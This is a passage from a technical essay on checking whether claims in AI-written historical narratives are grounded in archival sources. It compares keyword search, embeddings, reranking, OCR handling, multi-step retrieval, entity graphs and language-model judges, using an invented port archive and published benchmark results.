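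The dimension limit can't fully explain these failures. The researchers showed that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-document version, and the models had at least 1,024. Embedding models seem to have a more general difficulty with documents that list many unrelated things, such as passenger lists, probate inventories and muster rolls. An embedding search for a passenger who brought a spinning wheel may well fail even if "spinning wheel" appears in the list.

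BM25 is also unreliable when the wording changes. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the embedding models. The Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 38.9%.

### Merging and reranking

Since the two methods fail on different claims, most systems use both. BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so programs often merge the rankings and ignore the scores. Reciprocal rank fusion gives each passage

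$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{k+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

where *r* is one of the rankings and *k* is a constant, usually 60. (This *k* has nothing to do with the set size in the theorem.)

The formula favors passages that rank reasonably well in both lists. Suppose that in a larger port archive, embeddings rank P2 first for C2, but BM25 ranks it 400th. P2 scores 1/61 + 1/460, or about 0.019. The notice about luggage ranks 20th in both lists and scores 2/80, or 0.025, so it overtakes P2. If enough other passages also overtake P2, it will not reach the packet, even though one method ranked it first.

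In the poetry test, Zouak and colleagues merged BM25 with their strongest embedding model. The share of queries with the right poem in the top five rose from 71.7% to 83.6% for half-remembered poems, but fell from 74.8% to 61.6% for abstract descriptions. Merging helped even when the query for a half-remembered poem didn't quote it, so BM25 doesn't need an exact quotation, but it does have to find the right poem reasonably often by itself.

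We can't know in advance whether a claim closely copies its source or paraphrases it, so it is probably safer to take the top 25 passages from each ranking and let a reranker sort all 50. A passage that comes first in only one ranking will then still reach the reranker.

A reranker, usually a cross-encoder, processes the claim and one passage together and scores how relevant the passage is. It can relate "barred" to "no vessel be suffered", whereas an embedding model has to summarise each text separately. Scoring every passage in an archive this way is too slow, so the reranker only gets the candidates from the earlier stage. It can move P2 from 40th to first, but it never receives P2 if the earlier stage ranks it 400th.

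In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026) compared these combinations on 500,000 segments of Swiss newspapers from 1762 to 2001. They wrote 384 questions and measured ranking quality (NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top) and the correctness of answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the passages. All scores are out of 100.

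| Method | Ranking quality, top 10 | Answers with 5 passages | Answers with 10 | Answers with 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 66.0 | 52.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Embeddings | 63.7 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 58.3 |
| Both, merged | 74.4 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| Both, merged and reranked | 84.9 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 63.9 |

Merging clearly improved retrieval on this archive, and reranking did so again. The researchers had no ready set of correct answers and relied on a language model for much of the grading, so the order of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact scores. The queries were also questions rather than claims, so the results may not apply to a paraphrase like C2.

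### Old words, old names and old dates

The gap between a claim and its evidence is wider with historical sources, because a language model normally writes in modern English and the sources are in older English. Some words have also changed meaning. "Suffered" in P2 means "allowed", but an embedding model trained mostly on modern text might place the resolution closer to passages about illness.

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann searched for 1950s passages using 1970s vocabulary and failed to find them, which shows that even a twenty-year gap can hinder retrieval. Zouak and colleagues found a similar trend over a much longer period, using queries in modern Arabic. With equal word overlap and query length, the odds that an embedding model succeeded rose by about 31% with each era closer to the present, across four broad eras. BM25 showed no such trend. The researchers treat this result as exploratory.

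Two other papers make claims about historical changes in language without testing them. Konstantinidis and colleagues say changing spelling is one reason keyword search fails on old newspapers, but they don't measure its effect, and BM25 did slightly better than embeddings in their own ranking test. In *Reading Beyond OCR Noise*, Deshpande, Mondal and colleagues (2026) say their system for the legislative archive of Punjab is resilient to historical changes in vocabulary, but none of their experiments varies the vocabulary.

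Names change too. A claim about Oslo in 1850 has to be checked against sources that call the city Christiania. A woman may appear under one surname in a baptism register and another in a burial register. Embeddings may encode that Christiania is Oslo, but they are unlikely to encode anything about an obscure family. The literal-matching test by Fayyaz and colleagues suggests that even a small difference in the form of a name lowers a passage's score. A list of alternative names, compiled by an archivist or historian, lets the program search for each form.

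Dates can fail to match even when both texts are correct. In England the legal year began on 25 March until 1752, so contemporary records date the execution of Charles I to January 1648, while modern histories date it to January 1649. BM25 treats "1648" and "1649" as different words. The best remedy is to store each date in a standard form and search it separately from the text. Konstantinidis and colleagues attach the publication date to every newspaper segment and pass it to the reranker. In the port archive, a date field would also let "April 1847" match P4.

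If the sources are in another language, BM25 can match little except names and numbers. Embeddings can work across languages, but some models do this much better than others. Deshpande and colleagues tested 200 questions on an archive in Hindi, Punjabi and English, where the answer to a Punjabi question might be on an English page. They scored each model by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct page, so a perfect model would score 1. BGE-M3 scored 0.775, LaBSE scored 0.320 and MuRIL scored zero, although all three can process several languages.

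One fix is to add period language to the claim. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) classes such methods as expansion-based retrieval, in which a program, usually a generative model, adds words to the queries or the documents. If a model adds "vessel", "land" and "physician" to C2, P2's BM25 score rises from zero to 3.03. But the added words must suit the time and place, and a wrong guess will bring in irrelevant passages. There is little direct evidence on how well current models choose suitable words for particular decades.

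The other option is to add modern language to the sources. Zouak and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short explanation of every verse, then searched the explanations instead of the poems. When the queries were abstract descriptions, BM25's success rate rose from 39.2% to 76.0%, and the strongest embedding model's rose from 74.8% to 93.0%. When the queries were half-remembered poems, BM25's rate fell from 74.6% to 35.7%, because the explanations had replaced the words that people remembered. Searching both the verses and the explanations with embeddings and merging the results improved retrieval for both kinds of query.

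In a grounding check, only the retriever should use these explanations. The researchers examined 50 of them and found that 8% misread the verse. If the judge treated a faulty explanation as the source, it could accept a claim that the source doesn't support.

### Misread pages

Many archives consist of scanned pages converted to text by optical character recognition (OCR). Old type, faded ink and damaged paper cause errors. Konstantinidis and colleagues compared five OCR programs on newspaper snippets, and the share of wrong words ranged from about 12% to 53%.

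OCR errors often have only a small measured effect on search. Deshpande and colleagues compared their own OCR program, which read 80.0% of words correctly on 20 test pages, with Gemini 3.1, which read 89.6%. The correct page was in the top five results for 95.5% of questions with their program and 96.0% with Gemini.

Correcting the text afterwards had a mixed effect on retrieval from the Swiss newspapers. Gemini 3 Flash reduced the share of wrong words from 12.3% to 7.0%, but ranking quality for the top ten fell from 66.0 to 65.5 with BM25, from 63.7 to 62.9 with embeddings, and from 74.4 to 69.7 with the two merged. It rose only when the system also used a reranker, from 84.9 to 87.1. The study's summary presents corrected text as improving retrieval, which is true of the full system and some of the other measures, but not of ranking quality without the reranker.

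The port example suggests why searches can still work despite so many OCR errors. If OCR turns "Amity" into "Arnity", C1 still shares five words with P1, whose score falls only from 5.64 to 4.70, and P1 still ranks first. If a claim shared only one rare name with its source, an error in that name would reduce the score to zero. Paraphrase leaves fewer words to match, so it makes OCR errors more harmful. These cases can easily go unnoticed in an average over hundreds of questions.

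Duan and Guo lower the ranking of passages that the OCR model read with low confidence. They multiply each merged score by 0.5 + 0.5*c*⁴, where *c* is the model's average confidence in the passage. A confidence of 0.8 reduces the score by about 30%, and even an unreadable passage keeps half its score. This reduces the number of garbled passages in the packet. But the most damaged page in an archive may also be the only evidence for a claim, and the check would then be more likely to reject that claim because of the page's condition.

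Correcting OCR text can introduce new errors into a grounding check. When a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, corrected the output of one OCR program, the share of wrong characters rose from 3.66% to 4.80%. Konstantinidis and colleagues explain that smaller models tend to add text instead of repairing it. A grounding check treats the source text as evidence, so a word invented during correction could support an invented claim. It would be better to search the corrected text and also show the judge the original transcription.

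### Searching again with different words

When the first search fails, a language model can rewrite the query and try again. Deshpande and colleagues built a loop that retrieves five passages, asks a model whether the first passage is sufficient, and rewrites the query if it isn't. Allowing three rounds instead of one raised the ranking score from about 0.89 to 0.97. The answer score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, rose from about 0.18 to 0.35.

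These gains are promising but hard to interpret. The single-round score of 0.89 is higher than the 0.810 that the same paper reports elsewhere for its complete system on the same number of questions. The loop combines several kinds of change, including new wording and ways around OCR errors, so the improvement can't be credited to period language. Each extra round also takes time.

Rewriting queries takes more care in a grounding check than in a question-answering system. A rewrite might turn the claim "The harbour master wept as the sick were carried off" into the query "distress at the arrival of sick passengers", which P1 comes much closer to supporting. The model in the loop by Deshpande and colleagues tests whether a passage is sufficient for the rewritten query, but the judge in a grounding check must compare the passage with the original claim, or the rewriting could cause a false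 acceptance.

If a program searches again only after rejecting a claim, every unsupported claim gets several chances to be wrongly accepted. Running all the searches first, merging the results and judging the claim once avoids this, but easy claims like C1 then require more searches.

### Larger packets

The simplest fix is to give the judge more passages. If P2 ranks 18th for C2, increasing the packet from ten passages to 25 would include it. Larger packets also have more room when a claim needs several passages.

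Retrieving more passages helps less when the ranking is already good. In the Swiss newspaper test, going from 5 to 25 passages raised the correctness of answers from 52.2 to 59.3 with BM25 and from 60.2 to 64.8 with the merged ranking. With a reranker, correctness fell slightly, from 64.7 to 63.9. The reranker had apparently already put most of the useful passages in the top five, so the other 20 added mostly irrelevant text.

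In Bernardelle and colleagues' padding experiment, some models judged claims less accurately when unrelated material surrounded the right evidence. Retrieved passages may be more distracting than an article on an unrelated subject, because the retriever selects passages that resemble the claim. A packet for C5 could contain 25 passages about harbour masters, sick passengers and grief, none of which shows that the harbour master wept.

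Searching widely and then using a reranker to keep the packet small makes sense, but the reranker takes time. Konstantinidis and colleagues found that a strong reranker took over 2.5 seconds per query to sort 50 candidates, while a lighter one took slightly more than one second and was somewhat less accurate. For a narrative with 20 claims checked one after another, reranking alone would take about 50 seconds with the strong reranker or 20 seconds with the lighter one. A reader may be willing to wait that long, but a training run that checks many thousands of narratives would have to process claims in parallel or accept a weaker ranking.

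## Claims that no single passage states

A better ranking can make C2 checkable, because P2 contains the whole claim in older words. C3, the fourfold rise in April burials, is harder to check because it depends on two passages. Historical narratives contain many claims like C3, and the evidence needed to check one depends on how it was inferred from the sources.

### Five kinds of inference

C3 depends on arithmetic. To confirm it, the judge needs both burial counts, both dates and a division. But the searchable text of each entry is just a number and the word "burials", and neither number appears in the claim. Suppose the port's register covers 25 years, with one entry per month. BM25 would give all 300 entries the same score for C3. If the program broke the tie at random and the packet held ten passages, the chance of getting both right entries would be 10/300 × 9/299, or about one in a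 thousand. A date field solves this, provided the program looks up each month separately. Claims about chronology, such as the six days between the ship and the resolution, also need two dates.

Other claims join facts about one person. Suppose the narrative says that the physician who inspected the ships had buried a daughter the year before. The minutes record the appointment of a Dr Hale to inspect ships, and the burial register has an entry for "Ann, daughter of Dr Hale". Only the name Hale links the two records, and the claim doesn't contain it, so a search for the claim could easily find the minutes and miss the register. The check also needs evidence that both records concern the same man. If the port had two physicians called Hale, the claim could be false even though both passages are accurate.

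Generalisations need far more evidence. To confirm that most ships arriving that spring carried fever, the judge would have to know about every arrival, including the healthy ships. But a search for the claim ranks entries that mention fever above the others. If 12 of 90 ships had fever, all ten entries in a packet could describe sick ships, and the judge would see only evidence that supports the claim, even though it is false.

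Other claims rest on arguments from silence, such as "no ship landed passengers without an inspection that April". The evidence is that the log for April is complete, its keeper would have recorded a breach, and no entry mentions one. A retriever can't return a missing entry, so it returns whatever passages about landing it can find. The same reasoning couldn't show that C5 is false, because a harbour log is unlikely to have recorded anyone's tears.

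C4 concerns cause and motive. A good search might find both P1 and P2, but together they establish only that the ship came first. A record of the council's debate could settle the matter. Evidence of another cause could too, but a single search is likely to miss it. For example, the archive might have a letter from London, dated 1 March, that orders every port to inspect arriving ships. The letter would seriously weaken C4, but it doesn't mention the Amity, so a search for C4 might rank it very low. For causal claims, the program should also search for other explanations of the same event.

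### The odds of finding every passage

If a claim needs *m* passages, and the retriever finds each with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all found})=q^m$$

With *q* at 0.8, the packet is complete 64% of the time for claims that need two passages, 51% for three, and 11% for ten. A careful judge should reject a claim when part of the evidence is missing, so a retriever that works well on claims like C1 would still cause false rejections for over a third of the claims that need two passages.

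Assuming independence is convenient but often wrong. P3 and P4 have the same form, so a search that can find one will usually find the other. If the retriever always found both or neither, the probability of finding both would stay at 0.8. At the other extreme, if it never missed both at once, that probability would be 0.6. With three passages, the probability of finding all of them could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

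Passages can also compete for places in the packet. For a claim that links the Amity to a burial, the retriever might fill all ten places with passages about the ship, leaving no room for the burial record. Some passages are also much harder to find than others. If the retriever finds the minutes 95% of the time and the burial of Ann Hale 30% of the time, it finds both about 29% of the time, assuming the two are independent. Squaring the average of the two rates would give 39%, which is too high.

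*Combining Lexical and Dense Retrieval for Computationally Efficient Multi-hop Question Answering* (Sidiropoulos, Voskarides and colleagues, 2021) directly measured how often retrieval finds both passages, using HotpotQA, whose questions each require two Wikipedia passages. BM25 had both passages in its top ten for 32.0% of the questions, and reranking its results raised this to 47.6%. If the two passages were found independently and equally often, 32.0% would correspond to finding each one about 57% of the time.

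### FABLES, a test on novels

The most detailed evidence on checking these claims comes from fiction. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had five language models write 130 summaries of 26 novels from 2023 and 2024, which the models were unlikely to know already. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. Fourteen hired readers judged claims about books they had already read for pleasure. They marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted the book as evidence. Judging the five summaries of a book took about 11 hours, and the whole project cost $5,200.

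In a detailed analysis of 205 unfaithful claims, 50.2% took indirect reasoning to refute, while the book directly contradicted 36.8%. For example, one summary said that a man became a murder suspect because the killings were meticulous, when he was actually suspected because he had abused a woman in the story. In another summary, a mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. The reader rejected this claim because the confrontation never happens, which no single passage could show.

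The readers also found broad claims hard to document. One felt that 20 or 30 quotations could have supported a general statement about the plot. A reader commented that the proper citation for claims about an author's style would be the whole book.

Kim and colleagues then tested automatic checks on 723 claims about seven of the books, of which 654 were faithful and 69 unfaithful. GPT-4 Turbo judged each claim, either from the five passages (of up to 256 tokens) that BM25 ranked highest or from the whole book. The paper gives F1 scores, which combine two measures. For faithful claims, precision *P* is the share of accepted claims that really are faithful, and recall *R* is the share of faithful claims that the check accepts:

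$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{F_1P}{2P-F_1}$$

The false rejection rate is 1 − *R*, where *R* is the recall for faithful claims. The F1 score for these claims, which combines recall and precision, was 0.779 with BM25 and 0.932 with the whole book. Precision can't be above 1, and it should be at least 0.905 (654/723), the precision of accepting claims at random. With precision between these limits, the false rejection rate is 32% to 36% with BM25 and 4% to 13% with the whole book.

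The F1 scores for unfaithful claims narrow this down further. If the overall scores pool all 723 claims, only one pair of error counts fits each pair of scores. The last two columns below come from this calculation and don't appear in the paper.

| Evidence and judge | F1, faithful | F1, unfaithful | Faithful claims rejected | Unfaithful claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' own quotations, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.675 | 0.259 | 315 (48%) | 12 (17%) |
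| Five BM25 passages, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.779 | 0.249 | 219 (33%) | 28 (41%) |
| Whole book, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 0.386 | 48 (7%) | 41 (59%) |
| Whole book, Claude 3 Opus | 0.955 | 0.582 | 31 (5%) | 28 (41%) |

When the same judge read the whole book instead of BM25 passages, it avoided most of the false rejections but accepted more unfaithful claims. Both F1 scores rose, so they don't reflect the increase in accepted unfaithful claims. The judge caught more unfaithful claims with BM25 passages partly because it rejected so many claims. It rejected 260, and only 41 of those rejections were correct.

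The first row is the most surprising because the judge rejected almost half of the faithful claims even though it received quotations that a reader of the book had picked out as evidence. Kim and colleagues point out that many quotations were short and depended heavily on their context. For example, "He never went back" supports a claim only if the judge knows who "he" is and where he had been. The packet therefore needs enough surrounding text to make the passages understandable, even if it contains every relevant passage.

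These are 2024 models, and 69 unfaithful claims is a small sample. The test also left out claims that readers marked as partly supported or impossible to verify. Many claims like C4 would probably fall into those groups, so checking a historical narrative would involve harder cases than this test did.

### Newer models on whole books

Metropolitansky and Larson's VeriTrail study takes its claims about novels from new summaries of 22 of these books. Given the whole book, GPT-4.1 Mini rejected only 1.3% of supported claims but accepted 82% of unsupported ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 10% and accepted 69%. The study's retrieval-based check rejected 17% and accepted 30%. The same trade-off appears in FABLES, but it is steeper here.

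A judge that accepts nearly every claim can still look accurate if most of the claims are true. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with NoCha, a benchmark of 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims about 67 recent novels. One claim in each pair is true and the other is false, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so accepting everything scores zero. The claims in one pair differ on whether an expert can work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. She can't, because the "key" is a cure for a poison. According to the paper's annotators, the largest share of the pairs requires reasoning over the entire book.

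In *ClueWeaver*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several recent models on claims from NoCha. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 64.9% of the time and GPT-5 nano 60.4%. The best of six openly available models, Gemma-4-31B, scored 59.5%. These appear to be scores for single claims, where guessing would give about 50%. All the percentages would fit a test of 111 claims, which would put Haiku five claims ahead of GPT-5 nano. The researchers cut off books that exceeded a model's input limit.

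These are small, inexpensive models, and the largest models of 2026 would presumably do much better. But cost matters for a check that has to run on thousands of narratives, and the models cheap enough for this still seem unreliable on claims about whole books.

### Which inferences should count as supported?

In *The Idea of History* (1946), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood discussed a case in which the sources place Caesar in Rome on one day and in Gaul on a later day, but do not record how he got there. The historian infers that he travelled from one to the other. Collingwood called this interpolation and considered it entirely legitimate, because the evidence requires it. Adding the names of people Caesar met on the road, or what he said to them, would be a novelist's work, and C5 is an addition of this kind.

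Checks differ greatly in how they would treat Caesar's journey. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which tests summaries of books, tells the judge to accept only what the text explicitly states and to reject anything inferred. *Averaging Bias* (2026) also allows whatever the source "trivially" entails, but tells the judge to reject a sentence when in doubt. Metropolitansky and Larson accept claims that the source strongly implies. At the permissive end, Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *Reasoning with RAGged events*, told models extracting events from Thucydides to make "reasonable inferences" from context. That instruction was for extraction, but a judge could apply the same standard. The verdicts below are estimates of how each rule would apply.

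| What the judge may accept | C3, the fourfold rise | Caesar's journey | C4, the reason for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statements only | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Direct support or trivial entailment | Uncertain | Probably accept | Reject |
| Strong implication | Accept | Accept | Probably reject |
| Reasonable inference | Accept | Accept | Probably accept |

The first rule is too strict for history because it rejects simple arithmetic. The third is the closest to Collingwood's, but it rules out outside knowledge, and even inferring Caesar's journey depends on knowing that people have to travel to get from one place to another. So the rule has to permit ordinary knowledge of how the world works while excluding particular facts, such as which city is a capital. The distinction is not always obvious. For example, it is unclear whether ordinary knowledge includes the fact that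 a port council in 1847 would fear a fever ship.

The best argument for being strict is that language models are very good at producing plausible events, so plausibility is poor evidence that an event happened. *Critical Confabulation* offers a way to measure how poor that evidence is. The researchers built timelines of 156 little-known people from a collection of Black writing that goes back to the early 1700s. They removed one event at a time and asked models to supply it from the rest of the timeline and a date range. They had also removed documents they found in the training data of one family of models, to reduce the chance that those models could remember the answer.

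GPT-5-chat did best, at 59.7%, when it was also told the type of event, and most models stayed below 50%. Across all the models, scores were highest for events about a person's role (44.8%) and lowest for events about inner states and opinions (24.9%). These figures are approximate, because a program counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the real event, and the threshold was based on one annotator's labels. Still, they suggest that a model's guess about someone's state of mind will usually be wrong, even if it fits everything else that is known. C4 is also a claim about what people were thinking, though it has more evidence behind it than a missing event does.

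Strict checking also limits how much errors build up. If a narrative rests on five independent inferences, each 90% likely to be right, there is a 59% chance that all five are right. The reader can't tell which parts of the narrative are inferred.

The same paper also contains the best argument for being permissive, which comes from the scholar Saidiya Hartman. Archives reflect who had the power to create and keep records. Enslaved people appear in them rarely, and mostly in documents written by others. A rule that accepts only what the records establish will therefore favour the people who kept them and repeat the omission. In the port, the council left minutes and the harbour master a log, while the passengers on the Amity appear only as "eleven of her people". A strict check would pass a detailed history of the council and reject nearly everything written about the sick. Hartman's method,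 critical fabulation, uses storytelling to address such gaps without presenting speculation as fact.

A more general argument for allowing inference is that explaining why things happened is a large part of what historians do. Collingwood himself thought their main task was to work out the thought behind an action, which takes more than interpolation. A check that always rejects claims about motive would therefore reject most historical writing other than chronicles.

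The two sides are much closer on claims that are openly marked as inferences. "The Amity's arrival may have prompted the rule" fairly describes what P1 and P2 show, and a strict judge could accept it. C4 should still fail because it states the connection as fact. The word "may" can't be enough for a claim to pass, because "the harbour master may have wept" would then pass too. The judge should also ask for some positive evidence of the connection, such as the six-day gap and the shared subject of sick passengers. C5 has no comparable evidence. Judging inferences this way also depends on the extraction program keeping the word "may".

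### Searching in several steps

A program can find scattered evidence by using what each search finds in the next one. For the claim about the physician's daughter, the first search finds the minutes that appoint Dr Hale. The program adds this passage to the claim and searches again, so the new query contains Hale's name, which links the claim to the burial register.

Many HotpotQA questions require information from two passages. For example, to find when the actor Skeet Ulrich's current show premiered, a program must first identify the show as *Riverdale*. Sidiropoulos and colleagues used a reranked BM25 search for the first passage and an embedding search for the second. This combination placed both passages in the top ten results for 73.2% of questions, compared with 47.6% for the reranked BM25 search alone. The best multi-step system in their comparison reached 77.2%, but it had been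 trained on eight large GPUs. A version trained on a single small GPU reached 58.1%.

The probabilities of finding each passage still multiply, but the second search raises the chance of finding the second passage, which might otherwise be close to zero. If the first search goes wrong, the second usually does too. Asked which Golden Globe-winning actor was in *Little Fugitive*, the combined system matched the words "Golden Globe Award", began with an actress who had nothing to do with the film, and never found the right actor.

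Checking a claim, rather than answering a question, adds another risk. The program starts with the claim to be confirmed, and with enough steps it may find a chain of records that seems to confirm it. If the first Dr Hale had no daughter, the program could move on to another Hale who did. The judge should therefore treat "these two records concern the same man" as a claim that needs its own support.

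Retrieving in several steps helps less with long narratives. In Zhu and colleagues' test on NoCha claims, four established multi-step methods and one that divides the book among several agents scored between 55.9% and 60.4%. Retrieving in steps works better for arithmetic, because the program can search for April 1846 and then for April 1847. For arguments from silence, more searches for relevant passages can find a counterexample but cannot show that none exists.

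### Entity graphs

Another approach is to have a program turn the whole source into a graph in advance, with people, places and objects as points and the connections between them as lines. The burial entry and the minutes would both connect to Dr Hale, so a search that finds one can reach the other through that point.

Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative World Model*, tested this on serial fiction. Their system breaks each chapter into small records of events, relationships, secrets and who knows them, and links these in a graph. Each record includes its chapter and the supporting text, and links also show the period during which something was true. To answer a question, the system retrieves the most relevant records and everything directly connected to them. The researchers compared it with ordinary search, a simpler graph method called GraphRAG, and Graphiti, a graph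 that also tracks time. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 176 questions that each required at least two chapters, and only the evidence it received varied.

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Passages from BM25 and embeddings, merged | 17.6% |
| GraphRAG | 18.8% |
| Graphiti | 57.4% |
| Narrative graph, records selected for the question | 89.8% |
| All chapters so far | 85.2% |
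| Only the chapters that contain the answer | 100% |

The gap between the first and fourth rows is partly due to how the test was designed. Saifullah and colleagues discarded every question that could be answered from the top-ranked passage, so ordinary search was bound to do badly. They also chose question types that match what their graph records. Nobody else can repeat the test, because the books belong to their company. On 110 questions about public-domain books, ordinary search got 29.1% right, Graphiti 58.2% and their own graph 70.9%, but the graph's lead over Graphiti on these questions was not statistically significant.

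In an extra experiment that is more useful for archives, removing the labels that say what kind of connection each line in the graph represents didn't lower the score. Supplying the same records in chapter order, without selecting any for the question, cut the score to 35.8%, mostly because the needed facts fell outside the size limit. The benefit therefore seems to come more from small records and good selection than from the literary categories. Burial registers and port logs already consist of small dated records, so they should be easier to put in a graph than novels.

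The weak point is the program that builds the graph. When Chatzikyriakidis gave models outside knowledge to help them extract events from the first ten chapters of Thucydides, some results got worse. One model placed the battle of Sybota at the coordinates of Ambracia, a city that took part in it. Another, using retrieved text, recorded the writing of the book and its modern publication as events of the Peloponnesian War, along with the events of 431 BC. In the port, the program could record the date on which a clerk copied the register as the date of a burial.

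Chatzikyriakidis also converted the extracted events into a form that Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, can process. This allows exact arithmetic with dates, including dates BC, and reasoning along chains of causes. It would handle C3 very well. It could give false confidence in C4, because Coq can only prove that a conclusion follows from the facts it was given. If the extraction step had recorded "the sickness caused the rule", Coq would accept the proof. For the same reason, a grounding check should use a graph only to find passages, and the judge should read the passages themselves.

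### Reading the whole source

Checking a generalisation or an argument from silence requires all the source passages, or at least all those within some limits. The last two rows of the table show how well a strong recent model can use a long text. Opus 4.8 answered 85.2% of the questions correctly when given all the earlier chapters, typically about 80,000 tokens, and 100% when given only the right chapters. So it could do the reasoning, but it sometimes failed to find the evidence among the other text. Its score with all the chapters was statistically indistinguishable from its score with the selected records. The scoring was fairly lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it covered half of the main words in the reference answer. The test also included no false claims, so it can't show whether Opus 4.8 would accept unsupported claims as readily as the older models did.

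In Zhu and colleagues' system, a small model reads the entire book in segments and decides whether each contains a clue. A second step reads the chosen segments in their original order. The system scored 61.3% on the NoCha claims, against 49.5% for an untrained model of the same size that read the text directly. Because the model checks every segment, it can't miss evidence just because a retriever ranked it low. But a segment can look irrelevant until the model knows what is in another one, as the burial of Ann Hale would to a model that hadn't yet seen the minutes.

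For an archive, it may work better to choose the text by date and type of record, so that the selection doesn't depend on how the claim is worded. To check whether any ship landed passengers without an inspection in April 1847, the program could give the judge every log entry and every page of minutes from that month, along with a note of any missing pages. This is far less text than the whole archive. To check a claim about the share of ships with fever, a program can count the entries, and the judge only has to confirm that it counted the right ones.

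## Judging the passages, and telling a missed passage from a misread one

A wrong verdict on a claim may mean that the search missed the right passage, or that the judge had the passage and misread it. The verdict looks the same either way, but a better search can fix only the first error.

### Two kinds of judge

An entailment model is a fairly small neural network that takes one passage and one claim and gives the probability that the claim follows from the passage. Because it handles passages one at a time, the program has to combine the results, and a common way is to keep the highest:

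$$s(c)=\max_i P(p_i\text{ entails }c)$$

Here *c* is the claim and *pᵢ* is a passage in the packet. The claim passes if *s(c)* is above a threshold such as 0.5. The alternative is a prompted language model, which reads the claim and the whole packet and writes a verdict, often with reasons.

Taking the maximum works well for C1, because one line of the harbour log is enough, but it can't work for C3, the fourfold rise in burials. The probabilities in this table are invented, but a good entailment model would produce similar ones.

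| Evidence | C1, the fever ship | C3, the fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| P1, harbour log | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| P3, burials in April 1846 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| P4, burials in April 1847 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| P3 and P4 joined into one text | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The highest probability that any single passage gives C3 is 0.05, so the check rejects it. The model has made no mistake, and a more accurate model would give C3 an even lower probability.

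The program could also test passages in pairs, but a packet of ten contains 45 pairs, and every extra test is another chance for a false acceptance. If the model wrongly accepts an unsupported claim in 2% of tests, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 18% with ten tests and 67% with the 45 pairs added. Overlapping pairs tend to produce the same errors, so the actual increase would be smaller.

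A prompted judge can read P3 and P4 together, but a rule applied to its answer can still require one passage to support the claim by itself. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a judge assessed each passage and then gave an overall verdict. A program accepted "supported" only if the judge had marked at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For two claims, the judge correctly combined two passages but marked each as partial support, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information". For another claim, the judge had both counts it needed to check a percentage but did not do the division. The check of C3 could fail in either of these ways.

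### How strict the prompt is

Suppose a judge is confident to degree *p* that a claim is supported. If a false acceptance costs *a* and a false rejection costs *r*, accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pr*. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

$$p>\frac{a}{a+r}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad, and 0.9 if a false acceptance is nine times as bad.

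The instruction in the *Averaging Bias* prompt to reject a sentence when in doubt works like a higher threshold. The prompt allows paraphrase, but a judge could still doubt C2 because the town minutes require a physician to go aboard but don't mention that he has to inspect anyone. It might also doubt C3 because 3.8 may not be close enough to four, or because the register may be incomplete.

Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.99 for C1, 0.85 for C2, 0.75 for C3 and 0.10 for C5. With a threshold of 0.5, C1, C2 and C3 pass and C5 fails, which is correct. Raising the threshold to 0.9 wrongly rejects C2 and C3 and has no benefit, because C5 already failed. The higher threshold would be useful if the judge were often 60% or 70% confident in invented claims, so the right threshold depends on the judge as well as on how harmful each kind of error is.

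It seems better to tell the judge which inferences to accept than how cautious to be. The prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) allows reasonable paraphrase and direct inference, but the inference must be strictly logical and use only the supplied text. Under that rule, C2 and C3 should pass and C5 should fail. Rounding may need its own instruction. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B judged claims about statistical tables and often marked them false if they rounded a number even slightly. The researchers had to change the prompt to allow for small differences. A judge that did the same would reject "almost fourfold" unless its prompt allowed rounding.

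A prompt can also be too lenient for this purpose. The one in *Play Favorites* (2025) counts an answer as unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context, or if the task implies that the answer must be based on the context. That is sensible for general questions, but a request to "write a short history of the port" might not imply that every detail has to come from the archive. If the judge interpreted the request that way, C5 would pass, because no passage contradicts the claim that the harbour master wept.

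### Shared words and remembered facts

With only the four passages in the port archive, C5 should be easy to reject. A larger archive might also contain the sentence "The harbour master came down to see the sick carried off", which has every important word of C5 except "wept". A judge that relies on shared words could then easily accept C5. *Preserving Historical Truth* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models generally preferred accurate summaries but failed when an inaccurate summary used wording that appeared in the source.

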